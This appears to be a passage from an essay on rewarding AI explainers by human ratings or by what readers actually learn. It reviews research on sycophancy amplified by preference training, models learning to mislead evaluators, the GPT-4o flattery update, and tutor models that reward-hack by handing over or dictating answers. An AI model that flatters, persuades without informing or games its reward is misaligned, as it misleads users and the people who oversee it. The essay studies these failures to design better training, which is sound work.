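To fit the reward model, developers adjust its scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the picks people made. If the formula gave A a 73% chance and the person picked B, they lower A's score and raise B's. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a high score means that people would pick this explanation over its rivals, which may all have taught them nothing.

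The language model then writes several explanations for each new question. The reward model scores them in place of the raters, so nobody has to read them. The developers train the language model to make high-scoring explanations more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

Training on ratings can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. In the ideal case described by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the new probability of each explanation is its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

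Suppose one in five of the model's explanations of salt and ice contains an empty remark about "ionic dynamics", and people pick the version with the remark 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the remark then adds about 0.41 points to an explanation's score.

| Strength of training (β) | Explanations with the empty remark |
|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

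With the strongest training, the model makes the remark almost every time, although four picks in ten went against it.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They proved that training makes a trait more common when the untrained model's high-scoring answers show it more often than its other answers do. To see how often this happens, they used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore make a fault more or less common, depending on which replies score higher.

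### Why selection weakens a weak sign

Anyone who selects explanations for high ratings also selects for everything else that raises ratings. *New paper* (2018), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes this as one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose an explanation's rating is the sum of two independent, normally distributed scores, one for how much it teaches and one for how much it charms. If the scores have the same standard deviation, an explanation rated six points above average will typically get three of those points from teaching and three from charm. If the standard deviation for charm is three times as large, only about 0.6 of the six points will typically come from teaching.

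In this example, choosing by ratings still improves the teaching a little. It can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether it does depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If a few explanations get extremely high ratings but mislead readers, a developer who selects strictly enough by ratings will end up with those. If such cases are very rare, the ratings may stay useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the measure stays informative however high it gets, and the goal rises with it. Goodhart's law is therefore a risk to check for in each case.

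Selection also changes what a single report of understanding is worth. In the earlier illustration, 90% of the people who understood an explanation felt that they did, and so did 60% of the rest, so a report of understanding raised the chance that someone understood from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that training makes the explainer no better at teaching, but 85% of those who don't understand now feel that they do. The chance becomes

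(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.51

After the training, the developer can learn almost nothing from a report of understanding. Reports of confusion also become less informative, because the chance that someone who reports confusion actually understood rises from 20% to 40%. The share of people who report understanding rises from 75% to 87.5%, so a developer who looks only at ratings will think the explainer has improved.

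Hiring more raters doesn't solve this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who rate under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking whether they agree with each other will not remove it. For example, five readers who are all impressed by "ionic dynamics" will give similar ratings.

### Why clarity is worth manufacturing

A false feeling of understanding does more damage if it also stops people from asking further questions, as Nguyen (2021) argues it does in *The Seductions of Clarity*. Like Ylikoski, Nguyen thinks people use the feeling as a rough signal to stop investigating, because nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly. Anyone who can produce the feeling can therefore get people to stop before they find the flaws.

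Nguyen starts with what real understanding feels like to work out how someone might fake clarity. People suddenly see how things fit together, and afterwards they find it easy to sort new cases and explain them. A conspiracy theory can provide both experiences. It has a ready explanation for every event, and even explains disagreement by treating those who disagree as part of the plot. Nguyen quotes a Flat Earth film-maker who finds the universe "more manageable" now.

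People who invent such theories can design every part for its appeal, which gives them an advantage over people who are trying to get things right. The whole theory doesn't have to be convincing, as long as it holds up until people stop examining it.

Clarity can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Nguyen compares this to an excellent pastry shop, which makes it harder to eat healthily even though the baker means no harm. Likewise, a bureaucracy may adopt a simple score for its accounts, and the score may spread because people find it clear. Preference training reinforces whatever led people to pick one answer over another, so it could also make an explainer better at getting people to stop inquiring, without any developer wanting that.

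Nguyen presents the idea that clarity ends inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The danger of ending inquiry too soon should be smaller where mistakes are obvious, as when engineers with a bad theory of bridges see their bridges fall down. A person with a bad theory of climate change or morality may never be corrected so plainly.

There is already evidence that language models can shift people's judgments without giving them new evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible answers to everyday questions were on a 5-point scale. Some people saw an argument for the answer, written by GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen this model because a small panel found its arguments the most believable. The arguments mostly described circumstances in which the answer would be right, much as someone might argue that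 a dropped glass will bounce by imagining a rubber mat.

People who read the arguments rated wrong answers about half a point higher than other people had rated them without any argument. They rated right answers lower, by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in the other, perhaps because seeing a model argue for something obvious made them doubt it. The arguments therefore made right and wrong answers look more alike, so a reward model fitted to such judgments would be worse at distinguishing them.

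### Earlier signs of trouble

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a model gave before and after this kind of training. Some answers were about long stories and others were computer programs. The training raised the share of answers that people accepted as correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were actually correct.

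The study is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training had cut the stories short. In about 87% of cases, the model could not have found the right answer in what remained. The reward model hadn't seen the stories, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they fixed these problems in one of the settings and used a newer model, preference training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges. Together, the two versions suggest that preference training can improve accuracy when the reward model can check the answers, but is much more likely to reward mere persuasiveness when it can't.

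A commercial product later had a related problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and began to withdraw it three days later.

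The release test could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on much the same signal as the training. If people's approval is part of the reward, a developer needs a different measure to find out what the training did.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy grows most when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake in the question. They haven't tested this. If they are right, sycophancy is a particular risk for explanations, because the people who rate them are usually the people who asked.

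### Training on preferences and training on decisions

None of this evidence compares training an explainer on ratings with training it another way. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. The task in their study was to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a short text. They took 2,260 Reddit posts written before ChatGPT's release. A language model summarised each post, then wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary.

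Readers saw one text at a time, with an explanation that suggested what to look for, such as em dashes or run-on sentences, but gave no verdict. At first, three leading models wrote the explanations. Using these explanations, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and got 51.3% right, about the same as guessing.

The researchers then trained Qwen 3.6, an openly available model, to write better explanations. For one version, they used the 21,263 decisions to fit a simulator, a program that predicts how likely a reader is to call a text AI-written after seeing a given explanation. Qwen wrote eight explanations for each text, and the reward for each explanation rose with the simulator's predicted probability that a reader would decide *correctly*.

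For another version, 1,819 people made 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to those choices. The reward model had almost the same design as the simulator, and the rest of the training was the same. The main difference was therefore that people judged the texts for the simulator but chose between explanations for the reward model.

Preference training produced explanations that people preferred to those by the leading models in 62.2% of 550 comparisons. The researchers did not ask anyone to choose between preference-trained and decision-trained explanations, so the decision-trained ones might have been just as popular.

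In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 texts not used in training. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of explanation or to none. The table gives their estimates of how often people were right, after allowing for differences between people and between texts.

| What the explainer learned from | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
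| Real people's decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Simulated people's decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Its own success at the task | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| People's preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Examples in its instructions, no training | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Nothing further | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| (No explanation) | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

People were right almost ten percentage points more often with the decision-trained explanations than with the preference-trained ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They were right less than four points more often with preference-trained explanations than with no explanation, which could be due to chance. On AI-written texts, people who read the preference-trained explanations did slightly worse than random guessing.

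One of the AI-written posts shows what went wrong. It is supposedly by a student who is stuck on a project to build a computer processor and whose scholarship depends on passing. The preference-trained explanation described phrases like "falling apart" as typical of human writers under academic pressure. This hint sounds sensible but leads readers to the wrong answer. The decision-trained explanation pointed instead to "carefully balanced disclaimers" and to sentences that moved smoothly from the difficulty to an emotional conclusion.

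Shu and colleagues had another language model classify the hints. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the decision-trained explanations pointed towards AI authorship, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

Using the correct answers in the reward does not by itself explain why decision training won. Preference training never used them, but two of the other methods did. In one, Qwen wrote an explanation, then classified the text itself and earned a reward if it was right. An explainer can evidently become good at a task without becoming good at explaining it, since Qwen learned to classify 85.6% of texts correctly but people who read its explanations managed only 54.7%.

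The other method replaced the volunteers with Qwen, which simulated human readers and made 21,263 decisions. Given the same explanations, these simulated readers were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for real people. Shu and colleagues think that Qwen could already recognise AI writing. If so, its decisions couldn't show which hints would help someone who needed them, which would explain why training on simulated people gained so little. The successful version also used a simulator, but one that had learned from real people's mistakes.

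### What the preferences contained

The 18,891 choices help to explain why the preference training failed. For some AI-written texts, people chose between an explanation that pointed to an AI author and one that pointed to a human author. They picked the correct one 50.8% of the time. Their choices on these texts therefore contained almost no information about which explanation would lead a reader to the right answer, and no reward model could have learned this from them.

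People had a clearer preference for length, but only when the difference was large. They picked the longer explanation 58.7% of the time when it had over 50 more words than the other. When the difference was smaller, they picked the longer one between 49.7% and 52.7% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula puts the two preferences on the same scale. If nothing else differed, 58.7% would give the much longer explanation a lead of about 0.35 points, and 50.8% would give the one that pointed to the truth a lead of about 0.03. A reward model that learned both would give eleven times as much reward for the extra words as for pointing to the truth. Shu and colleagues subtracted a little reward for each extra word or part of a word, which limits how much training could increase the reward by adding length. They don't report what else people liked about the preference-trained explanations.

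The comparison has some weaknesses. In the final experiment, only 97 people read the preference-trained explanations, making 1,010 decisions, while 325 people made 3,779 decisions with the decision-trained ones. The website also did not offer all the versions at the same time, so the visitors who saw one version may have differed from those who saw another. Decision training also helped in a second task, deciding whether a Democrat or a Republican had given a speech in Congress. People who saw the decision-trained explanations got 61.7% correct, compared with 50.7% for people who saw no explanation, but that experiment had no preference-trained version.

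**Decisions and understanding.** The experiment measured whether people decided correctly, which they can do without understanding much. A reader who sees the words "carefully balanced" in an explanation may take them as a sign of AI and answer accordingly, without learning anything about how AI systems write. People's accuracy did not reliably improve as they judged more texts, and nobody was tested afterwards without the explanations. The results therefore show that decision training can help people decide correctly and that preference training can fail to, but not whether either kind of explanation taught people anything they could use on their own.

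Selection weakened the decision signal too. The simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with the decision-trained explanations, but they were right only 63.7% of the time. Its prediction was almost exactly correct for explanations trained on simulated people, which had not been optimised to score well on this simulator. Some of the apparent gain from decision training was therefore an error in the simulator that Qwen had learned to exploit. But most of the gain was real, probably because the simulator started with much more information about people's decisions than the preferences did.

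### The case for ratings

Where the right answers are known, testing people may take little more effort than asking what they prefer. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, asking for preferences took about 19,000 choices and testing took about 21,000 decisions. The decisions were useful because the researchers already knew who had written each text. The usual argument for ratings is that they take less effort than checking whether an answer is correct. Wen and colleagues note that the best way to check is to give several experts unlimited time, which is too expensive for large-scale training, while a rating takes one reader a moment.

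A better argument for training on ratings is that they are available even where there is no right answer to test against. If someone asks why a joke is funny or why a poem's last line feels sad, a developer can't check the explanation by grading the person's later decisions. The person's response is most of the available evidence, and producing it is sometimes part of the explanation's purpose. Unfortunately, Nguyen thinks false clarity is hardest to detect in these subjects, because mistakes don't cause obvious practical failures.

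Ratings can also help identify explanations that readers can't follow. Suppose a pension office explains a rule by quoting the law. The explanation is accurate and the office's lawyers approve it, but most readers give up halfway. Low ratings will show this within a day. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even though its users' ratings had helped train the model to flatter them.

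This suggests using ratings to reject explanations and a different measure to choose among the rest. The pension office could discard any version that more than a quarter of readers say they can't follow, then pick the remaining version that lets the most people work out their own pension. Extra charm would not help a version that had already passed the first stage. An explainer trained to pass that stage might still learn to make readers think they understand when they don't, so the office would have to keep checking whether people who say they can follow really can.

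Developers can also keep ratings as the reward and correct for known biases. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty, applied when a model agrees with a false belief, that would stop training from making the model more sycophantic. A similar penalty could apply to empty jargon, but the developer would need a program that detects it reliably, and the model may learn during training to evade that program. A penalty also helps only with faults that somebody has already noticed.

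Finally, people will go on using the feeling of clarity whether or not it is reliable. Trout advises scientists to ignore it and look at how well their theories predict. Nguyen replies that this suits people with almost unlimited time, but everyone else has to decide quickly when to stop thinking. If an explainer ignored how clear its explanations felt, many of these readers would stop reading before they learned anything.

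## Training an explainer on what its audience learns

If training on ratings favours whatever pleases people, developers can instead reward an explainer for what people can do afterwards. However, a typical run of one such method, from October 2026, requires about 25,600 conversations and 410,000 test answers, far more than researchers could easily collect from people. Researchers therefore usually have a second language model, the student model, talk to the explainer and take the test in a person's place.

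### Paying for the answer

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had a tutor model discuss a maths problem with a student model. The student model then tried the same problem several times, with the whole dialogue still in view. The tutor's reward was the share of those attempts that were correct, so the tutor could maximize its reward by stating the answer.

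To discourage this, the researchers had a third model judge each dialogue. If it found that the tutor had given the solution away or taught badly, they subtracted a penalty from the reward. The table shows the results for different penalty sizes.

| Penalty | Rise in share of attempts solved (points) | Dialogues that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained tutor) | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
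| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training tripled the share of dialogues in which the tutor gave the solution away. Tutors trained with small penalties also learned to leave the student almost nothing to do, such as by asking "2+3=?" as the last step. The table doesn't clearly show which tutor taught best, because a copied answer counts as a success. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accept that the true measure would be a later test of whether students can transfer what they learned.

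*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) had already addressed the danger of leaving an explanation in view during the test. It scored explanations of a program's decisions by how much they helped a student model predict the program's other decisions. These explanations highlighted words in a text. An explanation could reveal a decision without explaining it, by highlighting the first word for "no" and the second for "yes", and a student that could see the highlights would get every answer right. The researchers therefore withheld the explanations during the test.

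### A changed problem, with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed both the problem and what the student model could see. In one pair of problems, the tutor helps the student find *m*² − 2*m* + 1, where *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0. The student doesn't need to find *m*, because the equation gives *m*² − 2*m* = 7, so the answer is 8. The test then asks for *r*² − 5*r* + 10, where *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0. Remembering "8" doesn't help, but a student who has seen the trick can get 14 in one line.

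During the test, the word "(hidden)" replaced everything the tutor had said, so the student model could read only its own side of the conversation. The student was a small model from 2024, and nobody told it to act confused, so its mistakes were genuine.

The student model tried each test problem 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the dialogue. The researchers turned the two success rates into a normalized learning gain:

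gain = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

If the student's success rate on the problem rises from 0.40 to 0.70, the gain is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, so the tutor closed half the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 also gives 0.5. If the student gets worse, the gain is the difference between the two rates, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 counts as −0.10.

A judge model also checked each dialogue against two pass-or-fail conditions. Everything the tutor said had to be correct, and the tutor could not give away the solution. Giving it away included naming the key method before the student had tried anything, or asking a question that contained the key step. A dialogue that failed either condition scored −0.2, however much the student had gained.

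To test whether hiding the tutor's words makes the second condition unnecessary, Macina and colleagues trained versions of their smallest tutor with one part of the method missing.

| Training | Gain on the changed problem | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Reply beat the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
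| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student model's gain was the same to within chance. The student apparently gained about as much from copying the solution as from working it out. Hiding the tutor's words had removed the reward for giving the solution, but giving it didn't lower the reward either, so training left the habit in place.

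The last column shows scores from a separate model that compared the tutor's replies with those of human teachers at the same point in a dialogue. These scores distinguish the four versions much better than the gain does; a developer who looked only at the gain would have thought the versions equally good. The 13% in the bottom row is misleadingly low because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty and so couldn't give anything away. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures could change in another run.

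They also found tutors cheating during development. Some told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the part of the conversation that stayed visible. Others said nothing of substance and were rewarded for progress the student made alone. The judge now rejects dialogues in which the tutor dictates what the student should say.

### What the training added and removed

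Training the largest tutor on student learning led it to ask more questions and explain much less, though the reward didn't specify a teaching method. In simulated tutoring sessions, guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4% of its moves, and requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. Explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%.

The tutor also stopped setting independent work. A good teacher gradually withdraws help so that pupils learn to manage without it, but the benefit takes several problems to appear, and each training dialogue covered only one.

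Encouragement made up 1.7% of the tutor's moves before training and 2.0% afterwards. Macina and colleagues point out that the reward gave the tutor no incentive to encourage students. A student model also can't get discouraged and quit, as a 13-year-old can. Ratings from real pupils might have caught the lack of encouragement.

### A reward from the student's probabilities

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model to write explanations instead of holding conversations. Their teacher model sees both a problem and its solution, and has to write the steps that connect them. Its reward doesn't require the student model to answer anything. It comes from the probabilities that the student model assigns to words:

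reward = (how probable the solution is to the student) − λ × (how far the explanation departs from what the student would expect)

Suppose the problem is to add up the prime factors of 34,034, which are 2, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The answer is 50. The first term is high if the student model assigns a high probability to "50" after reading the explanation. This stops the teacher from writing something that sounds good but leads to a different answer. The term averages the log probabilities of all the words in the solution and gives extra weight to the least probable word, so that one baffling step lowers the term substantially even if the other steps are easy.

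The first term alone would reward an explanation that just repeated "the answer is 50". The second term prevents this by comparing two predictions at each word of the explanation: the teacher's, made with access to the solution, and the student's, made from the problem and the explanation so far. If the teacher gives "50" a 100% chance of coming next and the student gives it 1%, that word adds ln(1 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.6, to the departure. If the explanation has already given the factors and begun to add them, the student might give "50" a 95% chance, and the same word adds only 0.05. Stating the answer therefore adds little to the departure only if the explanation has led up to it.

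The number λ controls the weight of the second term, and it is hard to choose well. A teacher might point out that 34,034 is 34 × 1,001, which makes the factors much easier to find. The student wouldn't have expected that step, so the second term penalizes it, although it may be the most useful step in the explanation. Cetin and colleagues report that a poor balance between the terms produced repetitive and overlong explanations.

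They tested the reward by having a teacher model write 16 explanations of each problem and sorting them by reward into 16 sets. They trained a new student model on each set, then tested it on other problems without explanations. A set's rank correlated with its student's scores at over 0.89. This is good evidence that the reward tracks learning, at least in language models, which can study thousands of explanations without getting tired. The low-scoring explanations included small jokes and suggestions to check the result on a calculator, which a person might well have appreciated.

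### Whether a student model can stand in for a person

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took about 2,000 online chats between tutors and middle-school pupils, had models write the pupil's next message, and compared it with what the real pupil wrote. Models that had only been told to act like a student were right too often. When the real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one about 2% of the time, and still only 19% of the time when given a summary of how the pupil behaved in that chat. In one chat, the pupil wrote "yes", but another model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

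Small models trained on real chats sounded more like pupils, but they reproduced the pupils' mistakes only 5% to 8% of the time. This standard may be too strict, since even a good teacher often can't predict a pupil's next mistake. But an explainer needs practice with the mistakes people actually make, and it can't get that from a simulated pupil who makes different mistakes or hardly any.

Macina and colleagues avoided feigned confusion by using a weak model with real failings. But those failings aren't necessarily human ones. A small model may make arithmetic mistakes without holding any of the false beliefs that people get from riding a bicycle.

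The choice of student model also affects which explanations look good. Pruthi and colleagues gave a model the passages that people had highlighted in film reviews to show why a review was favourable or not. The model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5% with one way of learning from the highlights but stayed at about 75% with another, so a developer who had tried only the second would have concluded that the highlights were useless.

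Shu and colleagues made the most direct comparison and found that training an explainer on real people's decisions helped readers much more than training it on a language model's.

Better simulations may narrow that gap. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that simulations need an explicit account of what the simulated learner knows and how it learns. *StudentSim* (2026) trained one chess tutor with a purpose-built simulated student and another with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Competitive players rated the first tutor's advice more highly, but nobody measured whether learners played better chess.

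Few studies of language-model tutors measure what people learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 such studies. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, 10 measured what people learned, and only one tested transfer or later retention by the paper's strict criterion. Many of the studies had other aims, such as building a simulator, so the lack of a learning measure isn't always a flaw. But most claims that a training method produces better teaching still rest on the opinions of human or AI judges.

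### A trial in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested an AI tutor in a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The pupils all used Eedi, an online maths platform, and got help when they answered the first question on a topic wrongly. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. They also randomly assigned each chat to either a person working alone or LearnLM, a model that Google had adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

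| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first and last rows suggest how much a test on the same problem can overstate a tutor's effect. Human tutors beat written hints by about 26 percentage points when pupils retried the question they had just discussed, but by less than 5 when pupils moved on to the next topic. Some of that drop is expected because the topic was new. But a developer who rewarded tutors for pupils' second tries would mostly be rewarding an advantage that didn't last until the next topic.

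LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated about a 94% chance that it was ahead.

The trial can't show how LearnLM would have done alone, because no pupils used it without supervision. The tutors sent 74% of its messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Of the messages they changed, 44% needed a different pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Another 20% needed a different tone. The tutors were adding patience and warmth, which a reward based only on learning gains does nothing to encourage.

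The trial also didn't compare a tutor trained on learning gains with one trained on ratings. It had no long-term test, and a lasting effect couldn't have been traced to one kind of tutor anyway, because pupils in the tutoring group could get either kind each time. Only 27 pupils answered the final survey. Those with tutors rated the help 3.9 out of 5, and those with hints rated it 3.6. With so few responses and such a small difference, we can't tell whether ratings tracked learning.

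### Where learning gains run out

All of these rewards need a correct answer. A judge can mark a numerical answer like 14 right or wrong, but not an account of why the Roman Republic fell. Researchers could still test part of what such an account should teach, for instance by giving readers a new piece of evidence and asking which of two theories it supports. Training an explainer on that test would reward it for presenting the evidence fairly, but not for reaching a wise conclusion, which the test doesn't measure. Adak and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly avoided the problem by working on mathematics and programming.

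Benefits that come late are also difficult to train for, as the tutor that stopped setting independent work shows. Longer training episodes would help, and so would training with real pupils. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in which a system learned from high-school pupils' work which problem to set next. Pupils who used it did better on an unassisted final exam than pupils who had the problems in a fixed order. But such a trial takes most of a school year, so a developer can't run one for every change to a model.

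Sometimes people want the satisfaction an explanation gives. The pupil who enjoys hearing that a melody comes home to its own front door, or the patient who wants relief from shame, may gain nothing that would show up on a test of learning. The withdrawal test helps to identify these cases. A reward based only on learning would train an explainer to leave out what gives that satisfaction.

### A design that uses both signals

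Suppose a debt charity wants to train a model to explain why some people's debts hardly shrink even though they pay every month. Each month the lender adds interest, and only the part of the payment above that interest reduces the debt. Someone who owes £1,000 at 2% a month and pays £25 will owe £995 next month, because £20 of the payment covers the interest.

The charity trains the model to write explanations that people learn from. Volunteers read one version of the explanation. After it disappears from the screen, they work out how much someone with a different debt will owe next month. If the debt is £600 at 3% a month and the payment is £24, the answer is £594. Anyone who thinks the whole payment comes off the debt will say £576. The charity writes new questions for each round and keeps them out of the model's training.

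A student model can answer the same question before and after the explanation because it keeps no memory of the first attempt. People remember theirs, so the charity asks a separate group who haven't read the explanation. If 40% of them answer correctly, 40% is the "before" score in the gain formula.

Like the pension office, the charity uses ratings only as a minimum requirement. After reading the explanation and before answering the question, the volunteers say whether they could follow it and whether they would have read to the end on their own. The charity rejects a version if fewer than 80% say yes to both. It asks about reading to the end because volunteers in a study usually finish what they are given, while a worried client reading on a phone may not.

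Here are invented results for four versions.

| Version | Said yes to both | Answered correctly | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small regular payments keep you in control" | 96% | 34% | −0.06 |
| A worked example in pounds | 88% | 70% | 0.50 |
| The same example, shortened, with a friendly opening | 92% | 64% | 0.40 |
| A general formula with definitions | 58% | 73% | 0.55 |

The combined rule selects the worked example. Selecting by ratings alone would favor the first version, which leaves people understanding less than before, while selecting by learning alone would favor the formula, which many clients would abandon. In training, a version that is accurate and clears the floor receives its learning gain as the reward, and any other version receives a fixed penalty.

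The charity should read the versions on which the two measures disagree most. The first version probably reassures people so well that they stop thinking about interest, and removing the reassuring phrase would test that. The formula may need only smaller steps and a kinder tone. The charity should also check some versions that did well on both measures, because both could be wrong in the same way. Two months later, staff could phone a few dozen clients who read these versions and ask whether they changed their payments. The charity should keep that result out of the reward so that it always has one measure the model hasn't trained on.

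If the charity can't test enough people, it can fit a simulated reader to the answers it has. It would then need new answers from people after each round of training, because the explainer will learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

Several of these choices depend on the explainer's purpose. The charity may be content if clients pay more than the interest, even if they can't explain why that works. A school using the same example to teach percentages would want pupils to explain it and apply it to a savings account. The school might also adopt the rule against handing over solutions, but the charity shouldn't, because a client with a final demand needs to know what to pay today. The floor should be high for people who are free to stop reading, and can be lower for trainee advisers who have to finish the course.

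If a client has already cleared the debt and only wants to stop feeling stupid about it, the explanation is partly meant to bring relief. The charity could then count the rating towards the reward, while still rejecting anything untrue.
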